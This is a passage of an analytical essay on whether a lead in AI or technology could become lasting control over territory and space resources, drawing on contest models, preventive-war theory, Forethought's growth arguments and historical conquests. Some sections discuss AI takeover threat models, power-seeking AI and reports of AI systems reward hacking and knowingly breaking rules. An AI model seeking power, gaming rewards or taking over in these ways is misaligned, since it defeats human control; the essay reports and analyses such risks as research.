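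Suppose a remote mineral deposit would be worth 100, after all costs, to an operator that occupied it in 2040. Each year earlier that the operator arrives lowers the value by 10, because earlier equipment is cruder and more expensive. Two equal operators would prefer to wait until 2040, but each can take the deposit by arriving a year before the other. They keep moving their plans earlier until one of them arrives in 2030, when the deposit is worth nothing to it.

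If one operator has better technology and its rival could not break even before 2036, the leader can wait until 2035 and keep 50. If the rival could not break even before 2041, the leader can wait until 2040 and keep the full 100. The further ahead the leader is, the less value is wasted in the race. The law can therefore limit waste by recognising a claim while one claimant is well ahead of the others, but doing so gives the resource to whoever has the technological lead.

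The waste takes a different form when the law protects only what someone has already extracted. The economist Dean Lueck distinguished possession of a stock, such as an oilfield, from possession of a flow, such as the fish caught from a shoal. Someone who controls the whole stock can extract it slowly, while someone who owns only his catch must hurry before others take the rest. In the first months of the gold rush, four or five men would often dig within a circle six feet wide, because each owned the gold he dug up and nobody owned the ground. American law on space resources similarly gives miners ownership of what they recover but not of the deposit. If several operators could reach the same deposit, they would have a reason to extract it faster than they needed to.

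Leonard and Libecap argue that a rush need not be wasteful. They studied claims to river water, where claimants judged a site by visible features such as stream flow, terrain and nearby soil. They found no reason for the gains to disappear as long as searching revealed what mattered about a site, those features were stable, and others recognised each claim. AI could help meet the first condition by making surveys faster and more accurate. It does much less to get claims recognised, and that recognition is missing almost by definition where no accepted rule allocates the resource.

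### How a lead turns into a share

Race models usually give the whole prize to whoever arrives first. A contest success function is a formula that turns rivals' efforts and effectiveness into shares of a prize or chances of winning it. In a common version, the share of rival i is:

share of i = (a_i × x_i)^m ÷ the sum of (a_j × x_j)^m over all rivals j, including i

Here x is effort, such as money spent, and a is effectiveness, or how much each unit of effort achieves. The exponent m, called decisiveness, sets how strongly a difference in effective effort affects the result. With two rivals, the ratio of their shares is the ratio of their effective efforts raised to the power m.

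The formula represents a technological lead as a higher value of a. If both sides make the same effort and the leader is 1.5 times as effective, the leader gets 60% of the prize when m is 1, 77% when m is 3 and 98% when m is 10.

| Leader's advantage | Share at m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 10 | m needed for a 90% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 55% | 60% | 77% | 98% | about 5.4 |
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 89% | 99.9% | about 3.2 |
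| 10 to 1 | 76% | 91% | 99.9% | almost 100% | about 0.95 |

A 60/40 lead in resources has the same effect as a 1.5-to-1 lead in effectiveness. The claim that a state with 60% of world output might take more than 90% of the resources in space therefore requires an m above about 5.4, if both sides commit the same fraction of their output and are otherwise equal.

AI may raise an operator's effectiveness, a, by less than AI's own progress suggests, because it improves only some of the work. Suppose rockets and machinery make up 80% of the cost of a remote mine, and AI makes the other 20% ten times cheaper. The mine's total cost falls to 82% of what it was, so the operator is about 1.2 times as effective. Against a rival that spends the same without AI, the operator gets 55% of the prize at m = 1 and 64% at m = 3. To get much more, it would need AI to make the rockets and machinery cheaper too.

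The value of m depends on the resource, and scarcity tends to raise it. An operator that can occupy three sites a year and arrives one year early takes every good site if only three exist, which may be roughly the case on the Moon's sunlit ridges. If there are 3,000 equally good sites, the same head start secures a thousandth of them. Decisiveness is also higher where an occupation is hard to reverse, because a rival that catches up later cannot use its improved technology to win the site back.

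When defence is cheaper than attack, m can rise or fall, depending on when the contest takes place. While a place is still empty, arriving slightly earlier can decide who keeps it. Once several states are established there, cheaper defence protects the weaker ones from the leader. If attack is cheaper than defence, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* judges it to be for drones at present, arriving first is worth less, because the first occupant may be unable to stay.

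Nobody has measured m for a stretch of seabed or a disputed reef, so the columns of the table are assumptions. Assuming that m is 10 means assuming that a modest lead wins nearly everything. The formula also cannot represent denial. Its shares always add up to 100%, but two states with enough drones might each stop the other from using a reef, leaving both with nothing. And it treats each share as final, as though the losing side had accepted it.

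### When a divided resource stays divided

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) asked how long anarchy, a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above, can last. His examples include international struggles over the world's resources, claim-jumping in the gold rush, and fights between elephant seals. In his model, each side splits its resources between production and fighting. He found that anarchy lasts only if the decisiveness of conflict, m, is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and each side's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. Otherwise, anarchy collapses into disorder or gives way to a more organised system, such as a hierarchy.

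To see why, suppose two states hold 60% and 40% of a territory, spend the same fraction of their holdings on arms each year, and contest the whole territory again every year. If m is 2, the larger state's share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. If m is 0.5, it falls to 55%, then about 53%, then 51%. In this example, any lead grows if m is above 1 and shrinks if m is below 1.

A state with a 60/40 lead might therefore end up with more than 90% even if m is well below 5.4, as long as it can keep reopening the contest and its rivals do not change their behaviour. But reopening the contest means attacking places that others already hold, which may be much harder than occupying empty ones.

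Hirshleifer treated each side as a single actor. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, instead modelled groups with a collective action problem, in which each member would rather leave the fighting to the others. He found that production and fighting could coexist stably even when m was well above one. The balance became less stable as m rose and when the groups differed in how efficiently they fought. States are made up of ministries, companies and taxpayers who disagree about who should pay for a distant claim, so Hausken's model may fit them better. An AI system that could direct a state's efforts without these disputes would make the state more like Hirshleifer's single actor.

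The weaker side may also devote a larger share of its resources to fighting. Suppose two states have resources of 60 and 40. Each chooses how much to spend on arms and uses the rest for production, and they fight over their combined output. If m is 1, each does best by spending 25 on arms. That is more than 60% of the poorer state's resources and just over 40% of the richer one's, yet they split the output equally. Economists call this the paradox of power. It arises because the richer state has more to lose by moving resources out of production, and the poorer one has more to gain by seizing what its rival makes.

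If the two states have equal resources but one has arms 1.5 times as effective, the weaker side spends about 27.5% of their combined resources on arms and the leader spends 22.5%. The leader gets 55% of the output instead of the 60% it would get with equal spending. For a single prize, spending also depends on how much each side values it. With m at 1, a rival that values a reef 1.5 times as highly as the leader does will spend 1.5 times as much on it, which cancels a 1.5-to-1 technological lead.

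This response weakens as m rises. At m = 10, the weaker side would be matching the leader's spending for 2% of the prize. It would probably do better to give up or to spend the money on denying the place to the leader.

### Why a falling state may attack

A technological lead may also provoke an attack before the leader can use it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, starts from the puzzle that war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful settlement should leave both better off. This is true even when the prize can't be divided. If two states each have an even chance of winning a reef in a war, both would do better to toss a coin for it. But the loser of the toss may refuse to leave, and no authority can make it go.

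Powell argues that such promises fail most seriously when power is shifting quickly. Suppose a resource yields 1 a year, and both states value next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream of income is worth 10. War would destroy a tenth of that value, or 1. One state has a 0.5 chance of winning a war for the whole resource now, but only a 0.3 chance from next year, because its rival is developing better technology.

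If the declining state fights now, it can expect half of the remaining 9, or 4.5. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the entire yield of 1 this year. From next year the rising state could expect 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 by fighting, so it will not accept less. That leaves the declining state with at most 3.7, which is worth 3.33 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 4.33 to the declining state, so it attacks. If the rising state could guarantee the declining state a total of 4.6 and keep 5.4, both would do better than the 4.5 each expects from war. But the declining state knows that the rising state will have every reason to break that promise once it is stronger.

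The result depends heavily on who pays for the war and who sets the terms afterwards.

| Assumption | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer | What the declining state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| War destroys a tenth of the resource, and the declining state makes the offers (Powell's version) | 4.5 | 4.33 | Attacks |
| War costs each side 1, and the declining state makes the offers | 4 | 4.6 | Keeps the peace |
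| War costs the declining state 1, and the rising state dictates terms after the shift | 4 | 2.8 | Attacks |

In the last case, the rising state later offers only what the declining state could expect to get by fighting with a 0.3 chance of winning, which is 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to the declining state. A declining state has much more reason to attack if it expects the rising state to dictate terms than if it expects to keep some bargaining power.

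A state is more likely to attack if it is declining quickly. In Powell's version, the declining state attacks only if its chance of winning drops below about 0.32 by the next year. If the same decline took a decade, the rising state could avoid war by making small concessions over time. Faster research would speed up the decline and leave less time for these concessions. War would also be more likely if it destroyed less of the resource. If it destroyed only 2%, fighting would be worth 4.9 to the declining state and peace at most 3.83.

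Better intelligence would not necessarily prevent war. In many models war results from uncertainty, but Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. Days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East.

The model takes the shift in power as given, which leaves out the rising state's choice. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, summarises work with Alexandre Debs arguing that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments that a state decides to make. If its rivals can see the investment clearly, the state knows that they will attack before the investment makes it stronger, so it does not invest and peace holds. On this view, preventive war requires uncertainty about what the other side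 is building. AI may create a lot of this uncertainty, because a rival can photograph a data centre from orbit but cannot see whether the researchers inside have found a much better algorithm.

History only partly fits the theory. Monteiro and Debs (2018) observe in *An Economic Theory of War* that in models like Powell's, a rising state should avoid war and wait for its position to improve, yet Germany and Japan were rising when they went to war. The theory is also hard to test statistically because, as *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains, a test must measure how leaders expected power to shift, not just how much power states had. A government that wrongly believes a rival's AI will soon be decisive has the same reason to attack as one that is right.

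## Arguments that an AI lead could become lasting control of resources

In Powell's model, a rising state gains a better chance of winning one war. Some writers expect AI to shift power much further, giving the leader what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough to dominate the world. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition that also requires the leader to be able to keep its position indefinitely.

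A lead in technology may not last long, because rivals can copy the technology. A leader that wanted lasting control could use a temporary lead to take resources that can't be copied, such as a mineral deposit or a sunlit ridge. It might do so by conquest, or without fighting, by growing faster than everyone else and occupying what nobody owns.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how an AI lead could peacefully become lasting control of resources. It presents its conclusions as tentative. Countries have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling their output about every 30 years. If two countries keep growing at the same exponential rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same proportion.

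That could change if AI and robots did all cognitive and physical work. A country could then turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output and so more labour again. The essay illustrates this with a formula in which growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The economy's growth rate is k × Y, where Y is current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Output becomes infinite at the blow-up date, when t = 1 ÷ (k × Y₀). No real economy could do that, so the formula can only describe growth until it reaches some physical limit.

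Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and a growth rate of 3% a year. The rest of the world starts with 40% and, by the same formula, a growth rate of 2%. The leader's blow-up date, when the formula gives infinite output, is then about 33 years away.

| Time elapsed | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share | Leader's doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% | 23 years |
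| 50% of the way to blow-up (17 years) | 120 | 60 | 67% | 12 years |
| 90% (30 years) | 600 | 100 | 86% | 2.3 years |
| 99% (33 years) | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 12 weeks |

In this scenario, the rest of the world nearly triples its output but ends up with only 2% of world output. Most of the leader's gain comes late, when growth is extremely fast. Forethought accepts that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to dominate in this way, and thinks it may eventually be possible for output to double within weeks.

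Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much, as the essay acknowledges. If they are right, a 60/40 split stays at 60/40 and the first step of the argument fails. AI researchers tend to expect a larger effect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, in which more than half of those who answered saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But the question was about technological progress, which adds to output only after new ideas get through procurement and production.

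Economic output is also an imperfect measure of what a state could occupy, because machines matter more than GDP for controlling territory. When one industry becomes much more productive, its prices fall and it can shrink as a share of the economy. American farming, for example, now produces less than 1% of the country's GDP after huge gains in productivity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore argues that growth in factories, machines and power stations could be enormous even if GDP growth is not.

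### Trade, copying and other objections

The growth formula treats each country as self-contained, but countries that trade grow more like a single economy, so in practice the formula should apply to trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading and everyone else formed a bloc, the bloc would grow faster, and the American share would fall below 5% by the time the bloc was 90% of the way to its blow-up date. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

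Forethought thinks that AI could take the United States past this threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The analogy is loose, because a share above 12.5% cannot rise eightfold. It works only for the ratio of American to foreign output, and an eightfold rise in that ratio would put the American share at 73%. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so they could pass the threshold as a bloc without any such rise.

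No country could cut itself off from trade without large losses, because none makes everything it needs. Making advanced chips, for example, depends on companies in many countries, including ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. Forethought supposes that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, which would leave their shares of world output unchanged. A leading country might accept that loss if it could grow fast enough to recover quickly. It might also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that kept it ahead.

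But the damage could easily be uneven. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two thirds of its output while the others lost only one third of theirs, its share would fall to 43% and the others would grow faster than it did. Recovery would also be slower, because in the formula a smaller economy grows more slowly. An economy that had been doubling every year would need almost three years to recover from losing two thirds of its output, compared with 19 months if its growth rate held steady.

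Forethought finds diffusion the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover each technology, while a follower can buy it, take it apart or steal it. Japan and China spent decades growing faster than the United States, partly by adopting existing technology. AI spreads the same way. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that does better when it has more computing power to reason with, the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. A company that sells access to its AI also gives its customers material they can use to train their own.

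The leader's companies would have good reason to spread the technology. AI that can do the work of engineers is most valuable when combined with factories, machines and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. Forethought imagines American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to build advanced robots with German machines. If several AI companies competed for the business, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit. Either way, the robots would be in Germany, along with any that those robots later built.

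The US government could ban such sales, at a high cost to American companies. Forethought expects a government to go that far only in unusual circumstances, such as after a coup by a small group that wanted to dominate the world. More likely, the United States and its allies would extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

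Rivals may copy the leader's technology too slowly to catch up. Suppose the leader's AI does research at 100 times the normal speed, and a rival's engineers need a year to take apart a new robot and build their own version. By then the leader has made a century's worth of progress and the copy is obsolete. Spying would also be harder if the leader's secrets existed only in AI systems in a guarded data centre.

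This reply assumes that the follower relies on human engineers. A follower that could buy the leader's AI, or had its own AI a few months behind the leader's, could copy faster too. The outcome then depends on whether AI progress levels off before or after the new industry is built. If AI levels off first, the follower gets nearly equal AI before most of the factories are built. If the leader can build most of them within months, the follower catches up too late.

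Forethought's last objection is that a bloc that outgrows everyone else sets a precedent for some of its members to do the same to the others. If 100 people had equal shares of the world economy and 51 of them formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought considers this a weaker objection, since a national government can stop its own regions from breaking away and a shared ideology might hold an alliance together. An alliance with nothing in common except a rival would be more likely to split this way.

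A single company could also, in theory, outgrow the rest of the world. In one essay, Forethought supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machinery and other physical capital. If this doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. Forethought considers this unlikely and estimates that doubling would take about a year soon after AGI. At that rate the company would need almost nine years, during which its rivals would probably catch up or its government would step in. According to a later note in the essay, faster doubling seems more plausible if the company's AI has already gone through a burst of rapid improvement.

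### How fast industry could multiply

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses "industrial explosion" to mean a rapid and sustained increase in the rate of industrial growth. In the past, machines needed human workers, so adding machines without adding workers had diminishing returns. If robots could do almost all skilled manual work, they could run mines, build power stations and assemble more robots, and industry could keep doubling without more human workers.

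The paper gives two rough estimates of the speed. In the first, an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and three quarters of all factories work on making more factories. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half years. In the second, a robot costing $100,000 replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year. Because the robot works about five times as many hours, it earns $250,000 a year and costs $25,000 to run, so it pays for itself in less than six months. The second estimate can only hold early on, because each new robot would earn less once robots were common.

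Raw materials could slow this growth. People use energy equal to roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the paper calculates that capturing the solar energy falling on less than 2% of the oceans would let them use a hundred times as much. With current designs, the panels would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper. Reserves, other known deposits and estimated undiscovered deposits total about 6.6 billion tonnes. The paper predicts that better technology will extract copper from poorer rock or replace it. Until then, whoever held the best deposits could limit everyone else's growth.

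The state with the best AI might not have the fastest-growing industry. Another state could get ahead by investing more of its output, waiving planning permission or ignoring environmental rules. The paper warns that this might favour authoritarian countries. If a country with slightly worse AI built much faster and ended up with most of the world's robots, its lead would come more from how it was governed than from its AI.

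A leader could also use its temporary advantage to keep others from growing. According to the paper, it might buy up rare earth minerals and semiconductor materials. It might buy the best sites for power generation, or sign exclusive contracts for them, before others saw their value. It might file patents on an unprecedented scale or shape regulations in its favour. It might also build solar farms on the high seas or in space, where its presence would be hard to challenge even if the law was unclear.

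These methods differ in how much they depend on other people's consent. A mining contract gives lawful control under existing rules for allocating resources, but the country that granted it can cancel or tax it, as oil-producing states did to foreign companies. A solar farm on the high seas needs nobody's permission, though its owner must protect it far from home. AI would help with both by identifying valuable sites early, but the money, ships and guards would have to come from elsewhere.

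### Taking what nobody owns

Forethought's second argument starts from the fact that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that used a temporary lead to take most of the solar system's energy and materials would be far richer than everyone who stayed behind. The essay leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of these resources. The answer depends on how decisive a small advantage is in the contest for them.

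Even if countries divided space resources in proportion to their output, a temporary AI lead could have lasting effects. Suppose two countries have equal land, people and natural resources, but one has a large lead in AI and temporarily produces 90% of their combined output. Technology eventually reaches its limits and the other country catches up. With only Earth's resources, each would then produce half of the output again. But if they had divided space resources worth 1,000 times as much as everything on Earth in proportion to their output during the lead, the first country would still have about 90% of all the resources after their technology became equal.

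The leader would have to occupy the resources before its lead ran out. If it had reached only 5% of the useful asteroids when its rivals caught up, it would have gained lasting control of only that 5%. AI might design the mining machines in months, but a spacecraft can take years to reach an asteroid, and the leader would need to launch a lot of equipment before industry in space could supply itself. The argument also leaves largely open whether the leader could exclude rivals and whether they would accept its control. The Outer Space Treaty would give the leader no title to anything it occupied, and rivals that later matched its technology could dispute a division they had been too weak to prevent.

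*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar argument and gives one reason a division might last. Anyone who follows the leader into space must lift equipment out of the Earth's gravity, whereas the leader's industry is already in space. The paper also suggests that other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could if taking resources exclusively were a clear violation of international law.

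The paper extends the argument to other stars. It estimates that less than a minute of the Sun's energy output could accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light, fast enough to reach the ten nearest star systems in around a decade. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, as the paper suggests, the first to settle one might keep it indefinitely. Nobody has built such a probe or the self-copying machinery it would carry.

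### Sunlight in orbit around the Sun

The most detailed claims about moving first in space concern a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Capturing 0.1% of the Sun's output and turning a tenth of that into useful work would increase humanity's energy use more than a billionfold, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg published a plan to build a swarm of solar collectors by dismantling Mercury. The first collectors would power the mining equipment that supplied material for the next ones. The mining would take 31 years, but 99% of the material would come in the last four.

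Growth of this kind seems to favour whoever starts first. In an unpublished model based on the plan, but using asteroids instead of Mercury, a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years to build, and construction could begin between 2035 and 2060. In the model, the first builder's collecting area grows about 80-fold in the first four years after the feedback begins. If the first builder had spent $500 million to start the process, a rival that noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The first builder might also pass for an ordinary asteroid miner for a while, and could place collectors closer to the Sun to shade its rivals' collectors.

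Outsiders cannot check the model because they have not seen it, and its author describes the construction times as subjective. Critics have also pointed out that machines able to copy themselves in space could presumably do so on Earth. Every state that had them would then expand as fast as it could, rather than wait several years to begin. The technology is also a long way off, and nobody has built a self-copying mine or factory in deep space. A research programme larger than Apollo would be hard to hide. Growth on Earth might also settle the contest before anyone built a swarm.

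How much a head start is worth depends on how quickly industry doubles. If two states expand at the same exponential rate, the leader's advantage is:

leader's size ÷ follower's size = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If industry doubles every two and a half years, a one-year lead makes the leader only 1.3 times as large as the follower. The leader is twice as large if industry doubles every year, 16 times as large if it doubles every three months, and about 4,000 times as large if it doubles every month. The 80-fold growth in the unpublished model implies doubling roughly every eight months, much faster than the paper's example of automated factories. Disagreements about the value of moving first may therefore come from different estimates of how quickly robots can build more robots.

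Little existing law covers a swarm of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Spacecraft already collect sunlight there and no government has objected, so a state with a million collectors could claim that it is only using space, as the Outer Space Treaty allows. If the collectors left no usable light for anyone else, other states could reply that the state had appropriated the orbits, which the treaty prohibits.

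A leader might try to lock in its advantage by stopping others from leaving the Earth. Deliberately scattering debris probably could not do this, except on worst-case assumptions. Debris could make the most useful orbits around the Earth unusable, but that would keep others out of those orbits without giving the leader control of them, and it would harm the leader's own satellites too. A better way of blocking launches may exist, but using it would amount to an attack on every other spacefaring state, and the leader could no longer claim to be growing peacefully.

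### What rivals could do first

A state that believed these arguments would have a reason to stop the leader early, just as a declining power has a reason to attack in Powell's model. Analysts disagree about how likely states are to act on it. Patell and Guest place *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, at the high end of the range, and work by Zachary Burdette and co-authors at the low end. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, because the more decisive the advantage seems, the greater the risks a rival will take to keep the leader from gaining it.

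Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that rivals would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop an AI programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over work that appears harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over missiles in Cuba, if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself explosively. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so an AI race could also make a crisis there more dangerous.

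Peaceful growth would be harder for rivals to respond to than a military build-up. A rival may see its share of world output fall by one or two percentage points a year without any single event that justifies a war. If a treaty clearly prohibited a particular act, such as fencing off the lunar south pole, a violation would give rivals a more obvious occasion to intervene.

Rivals might also survive the leader's rise without striking first. To gain a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power, a state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could tolerate. Some analysts fear that AI could locate missile submarines or make missile defence nearly perfect. Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon, a political scientist, expects countermeasures to defeat such efforts, even those backed by superintelligence. Patell and Guest likewise say that several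 demanding technical conditions would all have to be met for such efforts to succeed.

A country with 98% of world output might still be unable to seize a nuclear-armed neighbour's mines. But nuclear weapons protect a state's homeland much better than its future access to an empty asteroid, because few governments would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over the asteroid. AI could therefore help the leading country take unclaimed resources even if it never lets that country dominate the world.

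### Whether the leader would control its own AI

These arguments all assume that the state or company with the best AI decides what the AI does. Rendall and colleagues think a race makes this less likely, because developing AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so competitors would spend less time and money on making their systems safe. AI systems trained by rewarding good results can learn to get the reward in ways that nobody intended, and according to Rendall and colleagues, some already knowingly break rules to get it. They cite, among other evidence, METR's investigation of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

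A superintelligent system could be dangerous even without hostility to people. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a system with the wrong goal could compete with people for energy and materials. If such a system ran a country's mines, factories and drones, it would control that country's territory. The risk is uncertain, but many experts take it seriously. In the 2023 survey, 40% of the AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

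In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the same danger to argue for racing. He said a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use part of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would choose to use its lead this way. Slowing down for safety would also leave less time to take resources. A leader that was one year ahead and spent nine months making its AI safe would have three months left in which to occupy anything.

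### Whether a leader could promise restraint

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could avert a preventive war by convincing rivals that it would never use AI to threaten their survival. Rivals would have two reasons to doubt such a promise. A penalty for breaking it that looks large today might seem trivial to a state with overwhelming power, and a later government may be the one that has to keep it.

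A leading state could not prove its good intentions by spending money, because an aggressive state has more to gain from looking peaceful than a peaceful one does. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 100 to any state, and an aggressive state would gain another 400 by crushing its rivals later. If looking peaceful costs 150, only the aggressive state would pay. A deposit that the leader loses if it breaks its promise to stay peaceful would work better. In this example, the deposit would have to be worth more than 400, and someone beyond the leader's reach would have to hold it.

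The paper also considers building the promise into AI itself. A developer could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specification, the document that sets out how its AI should behave. But users can often get AI systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent. Rivals would also need proof that the United States had no other advanced systems hidden in secret data centres.

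Partial reassurance might be enough. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first and a 50% chance that it would then use it to destroy the rival. The rival's overall risk of being destroyed this way is 12.5%. If American promises reduced the last figure to 20%, that risk would fall to 5%, which the rival might accept rather than fight a nuclear war.

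Restraint in this sense rules out only threats to a country's survival. A leader could keep its promise fully and still outgrow its rivals and occupy the best sites on the Moon. Forethought suggests that a credible promise to respect other countries' sovereignty could help the United States take more than its share of space resources, because others would have less reason to stop it. Rivals who expected this would probably ask for a share of the resources as well as the promise.

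## Case histories of earlier technological leads

No state has yet used a lead in AI to gain territory, so the evidence about how such leads play out comes from earlier leads in ships, guns, medicines and rockets. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 blog post for the research group AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, responds to the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over.

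### The conquistadors

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor Atahualpa hostage at a meeting and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean within a few years, sometimes from opponents with more cannons than he had.

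Kokotajlo argues that the Spanish and Portuguese invaders had better technology than their enemies, but not overwhelmingly better. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, and many of Cortés's men swapped their steel armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same weapons and training could have conquered Mexico. He therefore also credits the invaders' diplomacy and strategy, and guesses that these skills came from experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been building forts around Africa for a century. He may understate the technological gap in the Americas, where the Aztecs and Incas had no iron weapons or horses and their infantry had never faced a cavalry charge.

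In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave that June, Kokotajlo described conquest as persuading people to obey. Each victory brings the conqueror allies for the next battle, so a small force can grow.

Critics replied that Old World diseases were the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox reached Mexico with the soldiers the governor of Cuba sent to arrest Cortés, and it struck Tenochtitlan after he fled the city in 1520. Kokotajlo points out that it also killed Cortés's allies, that the city's defenders still fought fiercely, and that disease did not help Albuquerque. His answer is weaker for Peru. An epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac in the 1520s, and two of his sons fought a civil war over the succession, which one of them, Atahualpa, had just won when Pizarro arrived.

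Divisions among local peoples probably mattered more than either disease or steel. Barely one in a hundred of the soldiers who took Tenochtitlan was Spanish. Many of the others came from Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for decades. Ships got Cortés to Mexico, but his allies made up most of his force there and did most of the fighting against the Aztecs. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, one participant added that the Spaniards left native rulers and systems of tribute mostly in place for years, and took a very long time to establish direct control. For many towns, accepting Spanish rule meant paying tribute to a new empire instead of the old one.

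This way of gaining control depends on people to recruit. It might work for a state or company with a modest AI lead in a disputed borderland whose factions want outside backing. It would not work on a lunar ridge or the deep seabed, where the newcomer must bring everything it needs and has nobody to tax. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a later essay, argues that a superintelligence would have far better foresight than Cortés and could steer human institutions even with few resources of its own, but this argument also concerns inhabited places.

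Albuquerque's success was less complete than Kokotajlo suggests. Portugal wanted to stop others from trading in the Indian Ocean, and Kokotajlo says that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513. But Albuquerque failed to capture Aden that year, so Portugal could not close the Red Sea. By the middle of the century, merchants were again carrying large amounts of pepper through it to Egypt. Portugal's presence across the region did not allow it to exclude competitors for long.

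### Whether Europe had a military lead before 1800

Europeans had conquered about 35% of the globe by 1800, according to *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (Hoffman, 2012), and 84% by 1914, according to *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, a History News Network interview with Hoffman, an economic historian. He gives much of the credit to gunpowder, which he says let a small number of people exercise a lot of influence (*The Power of Gunpowder*, Caltech Magazine, 2016). He asks why Europeans came to lead in a technology that the Chinese had invented and that armies across Asia used expertly.

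He answers with a model in which two rulers decide whether to fight over a prize, such as territory or glory. If both fight, the model gives each of them:

expected gain of ruler i = P × z_i ÷ (z_1 + z_2) − c_i × z_i − b

P is the value of the prize, and z is the amount of resources a ruler mobilises. Each unit of resources has a political cost, c, which rises when subjects resist taxes or conscription. Setting up an army, a navy and a tax system has a fixed cost, b. The chance of winning is a contest success function with decisiveness m = 1.

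Both rulers fight if the prize P is at least b × (1 + c_2 ÷ c_1)², where b is the fixed cost and c_2 is the higher of their two variable costs. Together they mobilise P ÷ (c_1 + c_2) in resources. Hoffman assumes that armies improved their weapons mainly by using them, so in his model gunpowder technology advanced faster when rulers put more resources into fighting with it. The table shows three examples with a prize of 100 and a fixed cost of 20.

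| Political cost per unit for each ruler | Do both fight? | Total resources mobilised | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Yes | 50 | Western Europe |
| 4 and 4 | Yes | 12.5 | Eighteenth-century India |
| 1 and 2 | No | 0 | A strong state beside a weaker one |

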